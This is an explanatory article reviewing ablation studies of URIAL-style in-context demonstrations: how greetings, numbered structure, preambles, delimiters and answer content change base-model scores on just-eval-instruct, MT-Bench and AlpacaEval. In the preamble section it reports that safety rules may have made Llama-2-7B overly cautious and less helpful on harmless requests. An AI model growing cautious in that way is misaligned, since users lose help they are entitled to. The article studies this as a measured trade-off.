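# Which stylistic features of in-context demonstrations make a base model a better assistant: the evidence from ablation studies

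## What is a restyled demonstration, and what does an ablation of one test?

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from large amounts of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT begin as base models, which developers then train on example answers and human preferences until they reply as people expect an assistant to. A user can get part of the same result without further training by putting a few demonstrations, which are questions with their answers, in the prompt before the real question. The model then answers in the same manner. The style of the demonstration answers may matter as well as their content. For example, an answer that greets the user, sets out numbered points and signs off politely may work better than a bare correct one. Since 2023, several groups have broken such prompts into their parts to find out which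 of these features improve the model's replies.

### What a base model does with a bare question

A base model treats a question as text to continue, and many things other than an answer can follow a question on a web page. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model may repeat the question, generate more questions, add background on the topic, or answer incoherently or unhelpfully.

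Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, give an example from Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta. When asked a query directly, the model produced repetitive, meaningless text. When the researchers put the query between the kind of markers that chat models use, it gave a sensible reply but did not stop by itself, so they had to cut the output off at the end marker. Demonstrations provide more than markers do, because they give the model a pattern for where an answer starts and stops, how long it runs and what tone it takes.

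Base models can do better than this without demonstrations, depending on the decoding settings, which govern how the software picks each token from the model's predictions. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) set the temperature (the amount of randomness) to zero and added a penalty on repeated tokens. With those settings, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 out of 10 on single questions with no demonstrations, against 7.00 with the best-known demonstration prompt. The "no demonstrations" baseline in an ablation can therefore range from gibberish to fairly decent answers for reasons unrelated to style.

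### The parts of the URIAL prompt

The best-known prompt is URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment), which Lin and colleagues published in 2023. It is about 670 words long and has three kinds of components.

Lin and colleagues begin with a system preamble that presents the text below it as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, and explains where the queries and answers will appear. They describe the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, with no harmful or false content in its answers, and free to decline controversial topics. They also ask for answers that are well structured, detailed and engaging in tone, so the preamble and the demonstrations both encourage the same style.

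The delimiters are the labels "# Query:" and "# Answer:" and the rows of backquotes before and after the text of each query and answer.

The rest is three demonstrations. In the 2023 version, the first question is how best to torture a friend who stole money, and it calls for a refusal. The second is a legitimate but delicate question about how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating their rights. The third is a harmless question about the common types of renewable energy.

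URIAL, however, has more than one version. The code repository of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), where most of Lin's group worked, lists the original prompt, a later one recommended as safer, and a variant of the later one without a refusal. Huang and colleagues used the later prompt, in which the question about renewable energy comes first, the one about stolen money comes second, and one about deep-frying a turkey replaces the one about the detective. Two papers that report results "with URIAL" may therefore have used different demonstrations.

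### One answer, plain and restyled

A plain demonstration has a correct answer and no deliberate style. For the renewable-energy question, Lin and colleagues give "Solar energy, wind energy, …" as the typical plain answer, of the sort found in older instruction datasets. The restyled answer in their prompt looks like this by comparison:

| Part of the answer | Plain | Restyled |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming opener | None | "Hello! Absolutely, below are some of the most common types of renewable energy sources" |
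| Body | "Solar energy, wind energy, …" | Five numbered items, each with a topic, a colon and a few sentences of detail |
| Closing summary | None | A sentence on the advantages and challenges of all five sources |
| Sign-off | None | "Please let me know if you have any other questions!" |
| Disclaimer | None | None in this answer; the detective answer has a warning that coercive tactics are illegal |

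Lin and colleagues copied these features from ChatGPT and similar assistants, which often answer in lists. Their other reason was a token-by-token comparison of base models with their chat versions, which found that both usually ranked the same next token highest. Where they differed, the tokens were mostly stylistic ones, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". If further training mainly changes those words, a prompt that supplies them might have much of the same effect.

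The refusal was restyled in the same way. A basic reply to the question about the friend would be a one-line apology. The restyled reply expresses sympathy, declines plainly, suggests talking to someone trusted or reporting the theft to the authorities, and ends with a reminder that violence solves nothing.

The restyled answer in the table differs from the plain one in substance, although restyling is supposed to change only the style. The plain answer only names energy sources, while the restyled one also explains how solar panels, turbines and dams produce power, and is many times longer. If a model writes more thorough answers after seeing it, the cause could be the list format, the length, the extra information, or some mixture of these. An experiment has to separate their effects to identify the cause, and not all of the experiments do.

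### What the scores measure

Most of the ablations use just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 test instructions that Lin and colleagues assembled from existing collections. A judge model, meaning a language model that grades another model's answers, gives scores from 1 to 5 and writes a short reason for each.

Eight hundred of the instructions are ordinary requests. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 gave each answer to these requests five scores: helpfulness (how well it deals with the query), clarity (structure and coherence), factuality (accuracy), depth (thoroughness and detail) and engagement (how natural and human-like it sounds in conversation). The lowest engagement score is for a reply that is "robotic or boring". The other 200 instructions are malicious or otherwise risky, and GPT-3.5, a weaker model, scored the answers to them only for safety. A safety score of 5 means that the answer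 does not go along with the harmful intent at all.

Two of these scores overlap closely with the features being tested. Engagement is almost a measure of friendly tone, and clarity rewards visible structure. If a friendly demonstration raises engagement, this shows that the model copied the tone, but it doesn't show that users got better help. A rise in helpfulness or factuality would be better evidence of that.

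A model's safety score can fall as the model gets better at following requests. In the 2024 tests by Huang and colleagues, Llama-2-70B scored 2.16 for safety when it received bare questions and 1.74 when delimiters got it to answer properly. This is probably because the model rambled without delimiters, and rambling seldom contains usable instructions for doing harm.

The reported average is the plain mean of all six scores, so it mixes two sets of questions. Averages are also safest to compare within a single paper. Lin and colleagues report 4.33 for Llama-2-7B with URIAL, while Huang and colleagues report 4.19 using the later prompt, a sample of 200 instructions and GPT-4o as the judge.

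The other common benchmark, MT-Bench, consists of 80 two-turn conversations, each a question and then a follow-up, on subjects that include reasoning and coding. The judge scores each turn from 1 to 10, and there is no separate safety score. URIAL's demonstrations all stop after one answer, so the second turn tests something the prompt never demonstrates. Zhao and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the first turn.

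### Four ways to test a feature

The simplest ablation removes part of the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2 in three sizes with the delimiters, the preamble and the demonstrations each present or absent, making eight prompts per model. Zhao and colleagues tested every subset of URIAL's three demonstrations on Mistral-7B-v0.2, with and without the preamble. Removing a part shows whether the full prompt needs it. This method is poorly suited to isolating the effects of style, because deleting a demonstration removes its question, its facts and all its stylistic features at once.

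A deletion can also be less complete than it sounds. Most of the prompts that Huang and colleagues class as having no delimiters omit the hash signs and backquotes but keep the words "Query:" and "Answer:", and only the bare question leaves out those words too.

Replacement swaps part of a demonstration for something else in the same position. Huang and colleagues kept URIAL's three questions but replaced the answers with ones from GPT-4. This changes the tone, length and wording of all three answers at once, so it compares two writers more than two features. They then made a much narrower change, inserting a single sentence of refusal into GPT-4's answer about the stolen money. That is about as close as this literature comes to testing one feature alone.

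Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, worked in the other direction and added style to demonstrations that had no deliberate style. They took question-and-answer pairs from two existing datasets and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in named styles: longer, more human in tone, in three parts (introduction, steps, summary), with all three of these together, or as a refusal that still offers guidance. Their measure is value impact. Let $o(q)$ be the base model's answer to a query $q$, let $o_c(q)$ be its answer when demonstration $c$ is in the prompt, and let $v$ be one of the six scores. The value impact of $c$ on that score is the average change over a set of queries $Q$:

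$$\bar{\delta}_c^{\,v} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\bigl[v(o_c(q)) - v(o(q))\bigr]$$

On its own this number credits the demonstration with everything it does, including the basic service of getting the model to answer at all. To isolate the style, one subtracts the value impact of the plain original from that of its restyled version $c'$. The score without a demonstration then cancels:

$$\bar{\delta}_{c'}^{\,v} - \bar{\delta}_c^{\,v} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\bigl[v(o_{c'}(q)) - v(o_c(q))\bigr]$$

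The remaining effect comes from the rewriting. It can be credited to one named feature only if GPT-4o changed nothing else, and a rewrite for a warmer tone could easily change the length too.

Finally, some experiments compare whole prompts. AI2's project page *Tuning-Free Alignment Methods* defines the plain-demonstration baseline as a few fixed examples with basic answers, and URIAL as fixed examples with stylistic answers plus a preamble. When URIAL beats that baseline, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the restyling and how much from the preamble. Hua and colleagues' comparison of their own best prompts with URIAL has the same problem, because the prompts differ in their questions as well as their answers. Such comparisons can help someone choose a prompt, but they are weak evidence about any single feature.

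### Why adding and removing can disagree

Suppose someone tests two features, a friendly opener and a numbered list, in all four combinations, and gets these helpfulness scores. The numbers are invented.

| | No numbered list | Numbered list |
|---|---|---|
| **No friendly opener** | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| **Friendly opener** | 3.6 | 4.1 |

A feature's main effect is the average of its effects with and without the other feature. The opener adds 0.6 without a list and 0.1 with one, so its main effect is 0.35. The list adds 1.0 without the opener and 0.5 with it, so its main effect is 0.75. The interaction is how much one feature's effect changes when the other is present, which here is 0.1 minus 0.6, or −0.5.

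Suppose two researchers each see only part of the table. One adds the opener to a plain demonstration, sees a gain of 0.6, and reports that openers matter. The other removes the opener from the full prompt, sees a loss of 0.1, and reports that they hardly matter. Both measurements are correct. The effects of the opener and the list partly overlap, perhaps because either one is enough to make the model respond like an assistant, so each adds less when the other is present.

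In real prompts the overlap is probably larger. Deleting "Hello!" from URIAL's renewable-energy answer still leaves the greetings in the other two answers and the preamble's instruction to use an engaging tone. Also, when a prompt already scores close to 5, the top of the scale, no feature can raise the score much.

The effect of one feature can also depend on which others are present, as in Huang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-70B without demonstrations. The average score was 2.12 for the bare question, 2.98 with delimiters only, 1.74 with the preamble only, and 3.81 with both. The preamble lowered the score by 0.38 points without delimiters and raised it by 0.83 with them, so its main effect, a little over 0.2, matches neither change. The score fell with the preamble alone because the model answered 161 of the 200 test items by starting again from the word "Query:", and the researchers'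 truncation rule then left an empty reply. The 13-billion-parameter model didn't have this problem, and the preamble raised its score more without the delimiters (1.51 points) than with them (0.72).

Testing every combination of features settles such questions, but the number of prompts doubles with each feature, so five features need 32. Huang and colleagues tested all eight combinations of the three large parts of the prompt. For style, Hua and colleagues tested five of the eight combinations of length, human tone and three-part structure: the plain original, each feature alone, and all three together. Because they didn't test the features in pairs, their data can show whether the combined effect of all three exceeds the sum of their separate effects, but not which two features help or hinder each other.

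## How much of the gain comes from style at all?

The experiment that made restyled demonstrations popular compared whole prompts, so it is a poor guide to the effect of style alone, but it does show the size of the gain to be explained. In 2023, Lin and colleagues ran the base model Llama-2-7B on just-eval-instruct with four prompts: a template with delimiters but no demonstrations, a few plain demonstrations, demonstrations retrieved separately for each question, and URIAL.

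| Prompt for Llama-2-7B | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Safety | Average | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 3.05 | 3.83 | 3.14 | 2.69 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 2.90 | 162 |
| Plain demonstrations | 3.32 | 4.33 | 3.56 | 2.67 | 3.23 | 1.97 | 3.18 | 87 |
| Retrieved demonstrations | 3.98 | 4.52 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 4.02 | 2.17 | 3.72 | 157 |
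| URIAL | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 | 200 |

URIAL scores 4.33, which is 1.15 points higher than plain demonstrations and only slightly lower than Llama-2-7B-Chat, the version Meta trained as an assistant, which scores 4.47.

About a third of those 1.15 points comes from safety, which rose by 2.32 while the other five scores rose by 0.92 on average. Engagement rose by 1.42 and helpfulness by 0.90, although a greeting and a sign-off don't obviously make an answer more useful.

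### What else differs between the plain prompt and URIAL

URIAL has a system preamble, which Lin and colleagues adapted from Llama-2-Chat's, while the plain prompt has none. This preamble could raise several of the same scores as the restyling.

The questions probably differ too, because Lin and colleagues picked URIAL's three by hand. Some of the safety gain could come from having a refusal in the prompt, however it is worded.

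The demonstrations also affected length. Llama-2-7B wrote 87 words per answer after the plain demonstrations and 200 after URIAL. Extra words alone add little depth. Without demonstrations the model wrote 162 words but scored only 2.69 for depth, presumably because much of the text was repetitive or off-topic. Among the prompts with demonstrations, though, depth rose with length, from 2.67 at 87 words to 3.62 at 157, 3.68 at 179 (a longer version of URIAL with eight demonstrations) and 3.88 at 200. The plain prompt may have scored lower largely because the short answers in its demonstrations led the model to write short answers.

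The 1.15-point gain is the joint effect of a preamble, a choice of questions, longer answers and an assistant's style. Style could account for most of it or very little. Lin and colleagues ran the plain prompt only on Llama-2-7B, so their URIAL scores for the other two base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, have no plain baseline for comparison.

### Relevant examples without restyling

The retrieved demonstrations narrow the range a little. Lin and colleagues collected 800,000 instruction-and-answer pairs from public datasets, keeping pairs with longer answers. For each test question, they used a sentence-embedding model to find the pairs whose instructions were closest in meaning, and put those pairs in the prompt. They didn't restyle the answers or add a preamble like URIAL's.

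This prompt averaged 3.72, which closes nearly half of the gap between plain demonstrations and URIAL, or about two-thirds (0.61 of 0.92 points) if safety is excluded. Longer and more relevant examples therefore produced much of URIAL's gain on ordinary requests. The safety score barely changed, which suggests that URIAL's safety gain depends on something other than answer length or general answer quality. Of the other five scores, engagement was furthest behind URIAL, at 0.63 points, while helpfulness was only 0.24 points behind.

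Style could still account for more than the remaining third, because the effects of style and relevance may overlap. URIAL uses the same demonstrations for every question, so it achieved its result without choosing them for relevance. The retrieved answers could also already have some of the assistant-style structure that Lin and colleagues added by hand, since one of the sources, UltraChat, is a collection of conversations that ChatGPT generated.

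This comparison lacks a prompt whose examples are both retrieved and restyled. Lei, Hsu and Chen (2026) built a method that does both in *Best-of-Better-N*. They start from best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model, which scores answers for quality, picks the best one. To improve the N answers, they retrieve highly scored examples relevant to the query, have the language model rewrite them in the format and style of the task, and put the rewritten versions in the prompt. Their abstract reports better results on safety and mathematics benchmarks for the same N, but it gives no figure for restyling alone, which would require running the same retrieved examples in their original wording.

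Lei and colleagues' rewriting also has a different aim from URIAL's. They fit each example to the task, which for a mathematics problem presumably means using the layout of a worked solution, and they don't try to make it sound like a friendly assistant. Even a clean test of their restyling step would therefore provide only a little evidence about the effect of greetings and sign-offs.

### Changing the questions while keeping the style

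Lin and colleagues also tested changing the demonstrations' content rather than their style. On Mistral-7B, they replaced URIAL's three demonstrations with three different ones. The average score was 4.64 with the new set and 4.63 with the original. None of the six scores moved by more than 0.03, and answers averaged about 186 words with both sets.

The facts in the demonstrations, such as those about renewable energy, evidently mattered little here. We would expect this if demonstrations work mainly by setting a manner of answering, but also if the preamble produced most of the gain, or if any three sensible questions and answers would do. Mistral-7B scored so close to the top of the scale with both sets that a moderate difference between them might not have been visible. And because this model wasn't tested with a plain set, we can't tell from the result how much worse plain answers would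 have been.

### How good is the base model without any demonstrations?

The size of the gain depends on the starting point, and the starting point depends on how the software chooses each token. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the probability of choosing that token at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

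At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token, so a temperature of zero means always choosing that token.

Sampling temperature matters more for a base model than for a chat model. Suppose that at each step the base model puts 2% of its probability on tokens that would send the answer off course, such as the start of a new question. Over 250 tokens, the chance of never picking one of them is 0.98 to the power of 250, or less than 1%. Once the model picks such a token, it continues from there. At a temperature of zero, it picks one only when that token is the most likely.

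Base models tend to fall into loops when they always take the top token. A repetition penalty counters this by lowering the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In the usual implementation, a penalty of 1.15 divides a positive score by 1.15. If a repeated token has a score of 6.0 and the best new token has 5.5, the repeated token drops to about 5.2 and the model picks the new one.

URIAL's code uses a temperature of zero and a repetition penalty of 1.15, while MT-Bench by default varies the temperature with the topic of the question and applies no repetition penalty. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the original URIAL paper hadn't discussed this choice. The small gain they found for Mistral-7B-v0.2 under URIAL's settings appears again in another experiment, where the model scored 6.52 on the first turn of MT-Bench without demonstrations and 6.99 with URIAL. Llama-3.1-8B, a newer base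 model, went from 6.25 to 6.95.

Those gains are modest on a scale from 1 to 10. The official chat versions of the two models scored 8.06 and 8.27, so URIAL closed about a third of the gap between the base and chat models. On this benchmark, style can account for at most 0.47 points for Mistral and 0.70 for Llama, at least with URIAL's three demonstrations.

When Zhao and colleagues varied the settings, the temperature had the largest effect on the base model without demonstrations. With URIAL in the prompt, all settings gave similar scores except a temperature of 1 with no limit on unlikely tokens. A good prompt therefore makes the model less sensitive to the settings, and comparing prompts under MT-Bench's defaults would probably show a larger gain from URIAL. Part of that gain would come from the demonstrations keeping the model on task, and plain demonstrations might do that just as well.

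Lin and colleagues used a temperature of zero for every prompt in the 2023 comparison on Llama-2-7B, so decoding can't explain the result. The gain on MT-Bench is small partly because of the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues also ran the same two base models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 single-turn instructions. A judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo, and the score is the percentage of wins, corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 2.9% without demonstrations and 8.2% with URIAL. The base model's answers were decent when a judge graded them one at a time, but they rarely beat GPT-4-Turbo's.

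### Three random examples can do as well as URIAL

In a test by Zhao and colleagues, ordinary good answers without URIAL's particular style matched URIAL's examples on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and beat them on Llama-3.1-8B on the first turn of MT-Bench. This suggests that the style may not be the source of URIAL's gain. They replaced URIAL's three examples with three drawn at random from SkillMix, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers that GPT-4-Turbo generated by combining pairs of skills, and repeated the draw five times. They kept URIAL's preamble, which made little difference on MT-Bench in their own tests.

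The two SkillMix answers that Zhao and colleagues reproduce illustrate the style. One helps a community center plan a digital literacy course for older people. It opens with a sentence about why such courses matter, gives details under seven numbered headings, and closes with a summary. The other compares two measures of classifier performance, also under headings. Both answers resemble URIAL's demonstrations in structure, thoroughness and closing summary, but they lack the friendly opening and ending, with no greeting or invitation to ask further questions.

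If those two are typical, a model doesn't need "Hello!" in its demonstrations to get URIAL's score on MT-Bench. It may still need structure and detail, since SkillMix has plenty of both. MT-Bench also doesn't separately score engagement, which a missing greeting would most likely affect.

On AlpacaEval 2.0 the SkillMix examples did clearly better than URIAL on both models.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, wins (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, wins (%) |
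|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| URIAL's three | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| One from SkillMix, random | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| Three from SkillMix, random | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| Ten from SkillMix, random | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| URIAL's three plus three chosen from SkillMix | 8.6 | 8.2 |

The prompt in the last row adds three examples to URIAL's three, which Zhao and colleagues chose because they raised the MT-Bench score. Surprisingly, the six demonstrations together did worse on AlpacaEval than three random SkillMix examples alone. The added examples come before URIAL's in these prompts, so URIAL's answers are closest to the real question. Perhaps the model copies the nearest examples most closely, and the AlpacaEval judge rates URIAL's style lower than SkillMix's. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the result is evidence against the idea that URIAL's style is good for every benchmark.

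Most of the benefit also comes from the first few examples. For Mistral, one SkillMix example was nearly as good as three, and going from ten to fifty didn't improve either benchmark enough to justify the longer prompt. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. URIAL averaged 3.33 with no demonstrations, 4.62 with only its renewable-energy demonstration, and 4.74 with all three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the style of response from the examples but gets too weak a signal to learn much more from a large number of them. That is plausible, because a model can copy a manner of answering from a single example. But a single example, even a plain one, also shows the model that an answer should follow the question and then stop.

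Taking demonstrations from an instruction dataset isn't enough to match URIAL. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 training examples of varying difficulty, and random triples from it scored below URIAL on the first turn. They attributed this to lower quality, but quality here covers the accuracy, length, structure and tone of the answers, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these made the difference. Some Evol-Instruct examples worked very well. When the researchers searched the dataset for demonstrations to add to URIAL, the best additions brought Mistral-7B-v0.2 to 7.69 on MT-Bench, at least as high as the best additions from SkillMix. The search selected examples by their results on the same benchmark, so this score is probably too high.

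### Mismatching the questions and the answers

The comparisons so far change style and content together. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate them by keeping the style of the answers suitable but making their content wrong. The idea came from research on classification, a simpler task, where Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that demonstrations work almost as well with random labels as with correct ones. Lin and colleagues cited that work as a reason to concentrate on style. If the same held for assistants, a well-styled answer to the wrong question should be nearly as useful a demonstration as a correct one.

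The "URIAL" in this experiment is a version with no refusal. Its demonstrations are the renewable-energy question, a short arithmetic problem about selling clips, and the question about frying a turkey. All three answers begin with a greeting and use numbered points. Zhao and colleagues tested seven arrangements:

- no demonstrations;
- the questions without their answers;
- the answers without their questions;
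- all the answers moved along by one place, so that each follows the wrong question;
- for each question, a random answer to another question in the same category, such as coding;
- for each question, a random answer from a different category;
- the correct pairs.

They did this with URIAL's three demonstrations and again with six, adding three they had found by searching SkillMix. The scores are for the first turn of MT-Bench.

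| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Answers moved by one | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answer, same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answer, other category | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
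| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

Mistral and Llama scored almost as well with URIAL's three answers alone (6.94 and 6.83) as with the questions included (6.99 and 6.95). This comparison tests the answers as a whole rather than their style alone, because the answers keep all their facts. They also usually restate the question in their opening lines ("Here are some common types of…"), so a reader could reconstruct most of what was deleted. With six demonstrations, the answers alone gave only about half the gain from correct question-answer pairs, so the questions do matter once the demonstrations are more varied.

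The most telling change to URIAL's three demonstrations moves the answers by one place, so that each question is paired with the answer to another. The prompt keeps every greeting, numbered point and fact, and the three answers have much the same style, so only the match between question and answer is lost. The score fell to 5.04 on Mistral and 5.69 on Llama, well below the score with no demonstrations. Assistant style alone is therefore not enough to produce the gain, and the claim that style matters more than content must at least be limited to demonstrations whose answers address their questions.

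Zhao and colleagues compared demonstrations whose questions were paired with random answers, either from the same category as the question or from a different one. The content was wrong in both cases, but with three demonstrations, both models scored more than two points higher with same-category answers. They argue that these answers at least had a style that suited the question, and conclude that correct content and, especially, correct style are crucial.

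The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. An answer to a different coding question has the form of a coding answer, but it also contains code, technical vocabulary and perhaps part of a usable method. It is therefore closer to a correct answer in both style and substance, and the two-point difference could come from either.

"Style" also has a different meaning here. Zhao and colleagues use it for the form that fits a kind of task, such as code for a programming question or verse for a poem request, while Lin and colleagues used it mostly for an assistant's manner, which stays the same across tasks. A reply to a programming question that greets the user warmly and then gives a turkey recipe has an assistant's manner but the wrong form for the task. The experiment bears on whether form should fit the task, and much less on whether a friendly opener or a closing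 summary helps.

Demonstrations with suitable style but wrong content also failed to improve on the base model alone. With three demonstrations, the same-category answers scored 0.28 below that baseline on Mistral and 0.01 above it on Llama. With six, they scored well below it on both. These results don't rule out a benefit from style, because the harm done by wrong answers may hide it.

A further test on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the chat version of the same model, suggests that much of the damage from mismatched answers comes from the misleading examples themselves, whatever the base model gains from their style. The chat model already answers like an assistant, so it has little style left to learn from the demonstrations. URIAL's correct pairs slightly lowered its score, from 7.92 to 7.58. Moving the answers by one place lowered it to 6.09, and random answers from another category lowered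 it to 5.69. The chat model therefore lost 1.5 points from the moved answers, compared with just under 2 for the base model.

The results with six demonstrations are less orderly. Moving the answers was the worst arrangement for Llama, at 2.13, but for Mistral it was better than using random answers from the same category. Random answers from another category brought Mistral down to 1.50 but left Llama at 4.36. Zhao and colleagues give one score for each arrangement and don't measure how much it would vary with a different random draw, so the ranking of the bad arrangements is uncertain. The top two places are more dependable, because in all four columns the correct pairs scored highest and the answers without questions came next.

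The experiment doesn't test correct answers in a plain style. Its prompts pair correct content with assistant style, and incorrect content with styles that may or may not suit the question. Measuring how much of the gain comes from restyling would require removing the assistant style while keeping the question, facts, preamble and decoding settings the same.

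## Does the system preamble matter once demonstrations are present?

The system preamble is one of the differences between URIAL and the plain prompt Lin and colleagues compared it with, so it could account for some of URIAL's lead. In 2024 Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test, adding the preamble to Llama-2 prompts with and without demonstrations. With demonstrations, the preamble hardly changed the average score, though it made the smallest model's answers safer and slightly less helpful.

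### All eight combinations

Huang and colleagues used the later version of URIAL, in which about 100 of the roughly 900 words are preamble. They tested every combination of delimiters, preamble and demonstrations on the base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). Each model answered 100 ordinary and 100 risky instructions from just-eval-instruct, always choosing the most likely next token, and GPT-4o scored the answers. They compressed the largest model's weights to 4 bits each because they lacked the resources to run it at full precision.

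These are the averages over all six scores:

| Delimiters | Preamble | Demonstrations | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.79 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.77 |
| No | No | Yes | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| Yes | No | No | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| No | Yes | No | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 |
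| No | No | No | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |

Only the bare question in the bottom row lacks the labels "Query:" and "Answer:" as well as the hash signs and backquotes.

The demonstrations matter much more than the other two parts. The lowest score with them (4.19, on the 7B model) is higher than the highest score without them (3.81, on the 70B model). The separate scores for the 70B model show what each part contributes to the full prompt:

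| Prompt for Llama-2-70B | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Safety | Average | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 4.93 | 4.96 | 4.79 | 4.33 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 4.83 | 175 |
| Without the preamble | 4.88 | 4.96 | 4.73 | 4.30 | 4.90 | 4.97 | 4.79 | 172 |
| Without the delimiters | 4.84 | 4.94 | 4.67 | 4.29 | 4.88 | 5.00 | 4.77 | 170 |
| Without the demonstrations | 3.80 | 4.58 | 4.15 | 2.66 | 3.23 | 4.43 | 3.81 | 94 |

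Removing the demonstrations lowered scores by 1.02 points on average. The largest drops were in engagement (1.71) and depth (1.67), while clarity fell by only 0.38. Answers also shrank to about half their length.

The prompt without demonstrations still includes the preamble, with its instruction to give detailed, well-structured answers in an engaging tone, but the model wrote short answers that GPT-4o rated as shallow and rather dull. For this base model, describing the desired style worked much less well than showing examples of it.

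On the smaller models, too, removing the demonstrations from the full prompt lowered engagement and depth scores by 1.2 to 1.5 points. The 7B model's safety score fell even more, from 4.97 to 3.19. Style can't account for all of these losses, because removing the demonstrations also removes content, including the prompt's only example of a refusal.

### What the preamble changes when the demonstrations are there

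With the demonstrations present, adding the preamble changed the average score by between −0.11 and +0.06. The table shows the scores with and without the preamble, listing the 100 ordinary requests separately from safety.

| Model | Delimiters | Helpfulness | Safety | Change in the mean of the five ordinary scores | Change in the average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | No | 4.36 to 4.25 | 4.17 to 5.00 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
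| 7B | Yes | 4.29 to 4.05 | 4.75 to 4.97 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| 13B | No | 4.50 to 4.46 | 4.70 to 4.92 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| 13B | Yes | 4.45 to 4.41 | 4.81 to 4.95 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| 70B | No | 4.83 to 4.84 | 4.99 to 5.00 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| 70B | Yes | 4.88 to 4.93 | 4.97 to 5.00 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

On the 7B model, safety improves a lot, but the average changes little because safety counts for only a sixth of it. Where Huang and colleagues publish counts of individual safety scores, most unsafe answers score 1. If the same is true here, a mean of 4.17 corresponds to about 21 unsafe answers in 100, and a mean of 4.75 to about six. With the preamble and no delimiters, all 100 answers scored 5.

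The likely cause is the wording of the preamble, which forbids harmful content "even if it may be helpful" and lets the model decline controversial topics. But that level of safety also depends on the demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the demonstrations' answers with GPT-4's and kept the preamble and delimiters, the 7B model scored only 3.50 for safety.

The loss of helpfulness on the 7B model is harder to explain. The safety rules may have made the model too cautious with harmless requests. But with delimiters, clarity also fell by 0.23, and caution doesn't obviously make an answer less clear. Alternatively, a small model may perform less well with a longer prompt. Huang and colleagues didn't examine the answers for either cause.

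They did find a similar loss of helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta trained as an assistant, when they ran it without demonstrations. Adding the model's own safety preamble lowered its helpfulness score by more than 0.3 points, while its safety score stayed at 5.00. So safety rules can make a small model less helpful even when the prompt doesn't include a long set of examples.

Huang and colleagues describe a trade-off between helpfulness and safety on both the 7B and the 13B models. The evidence for the 13B model is weak. Its helpfulness fell by 0.04, a total of four points across 100 answers, and without delimiters its clarity, factuality and engagement all rose slightly.

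At 70B the trade-off disappears, since helpfulness and safety both rose slightly with the preamble. The model already scored at least 4.97 for safety with the demonstrations alone, so the preamble could add almost nothing there. Helpfulness had plenty of room to fall, so its slight rise is some evidence that a larger model can follow safety rules without becoming less useful. The preamble may still matter for safety at 70B, because a harder set of risky requests might reveal a difference between the two prompts.

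### Does the preamble's advice on style add anything?

Huang and colleagues also replaced URIAL's preamble with the one from Llama-2-Chat. Both describe the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, and both prohibit harmful content. Only URIAL's includes instructions to be structured, detailed and engaging. Llama-2-Chat's instead includes instructions to explain why a nonsensical question makes no sense, and not to give false information when the assistant doesn't know the answer.

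With URIAL's delimiters and demonstrations, the two preambles gave almost the same depth and engagement scores:

| Model | Depth, URIAL preamble | Depth, Llama-2-Chat preamble | Engagement, URIAL preamble | Engagement, Llama-2-Chat preamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.68 | 3.68 | 4.23 | 4.21 |
| 13B | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| 70B | 4.33 | 4.37 | 4.94 | 4.92 |

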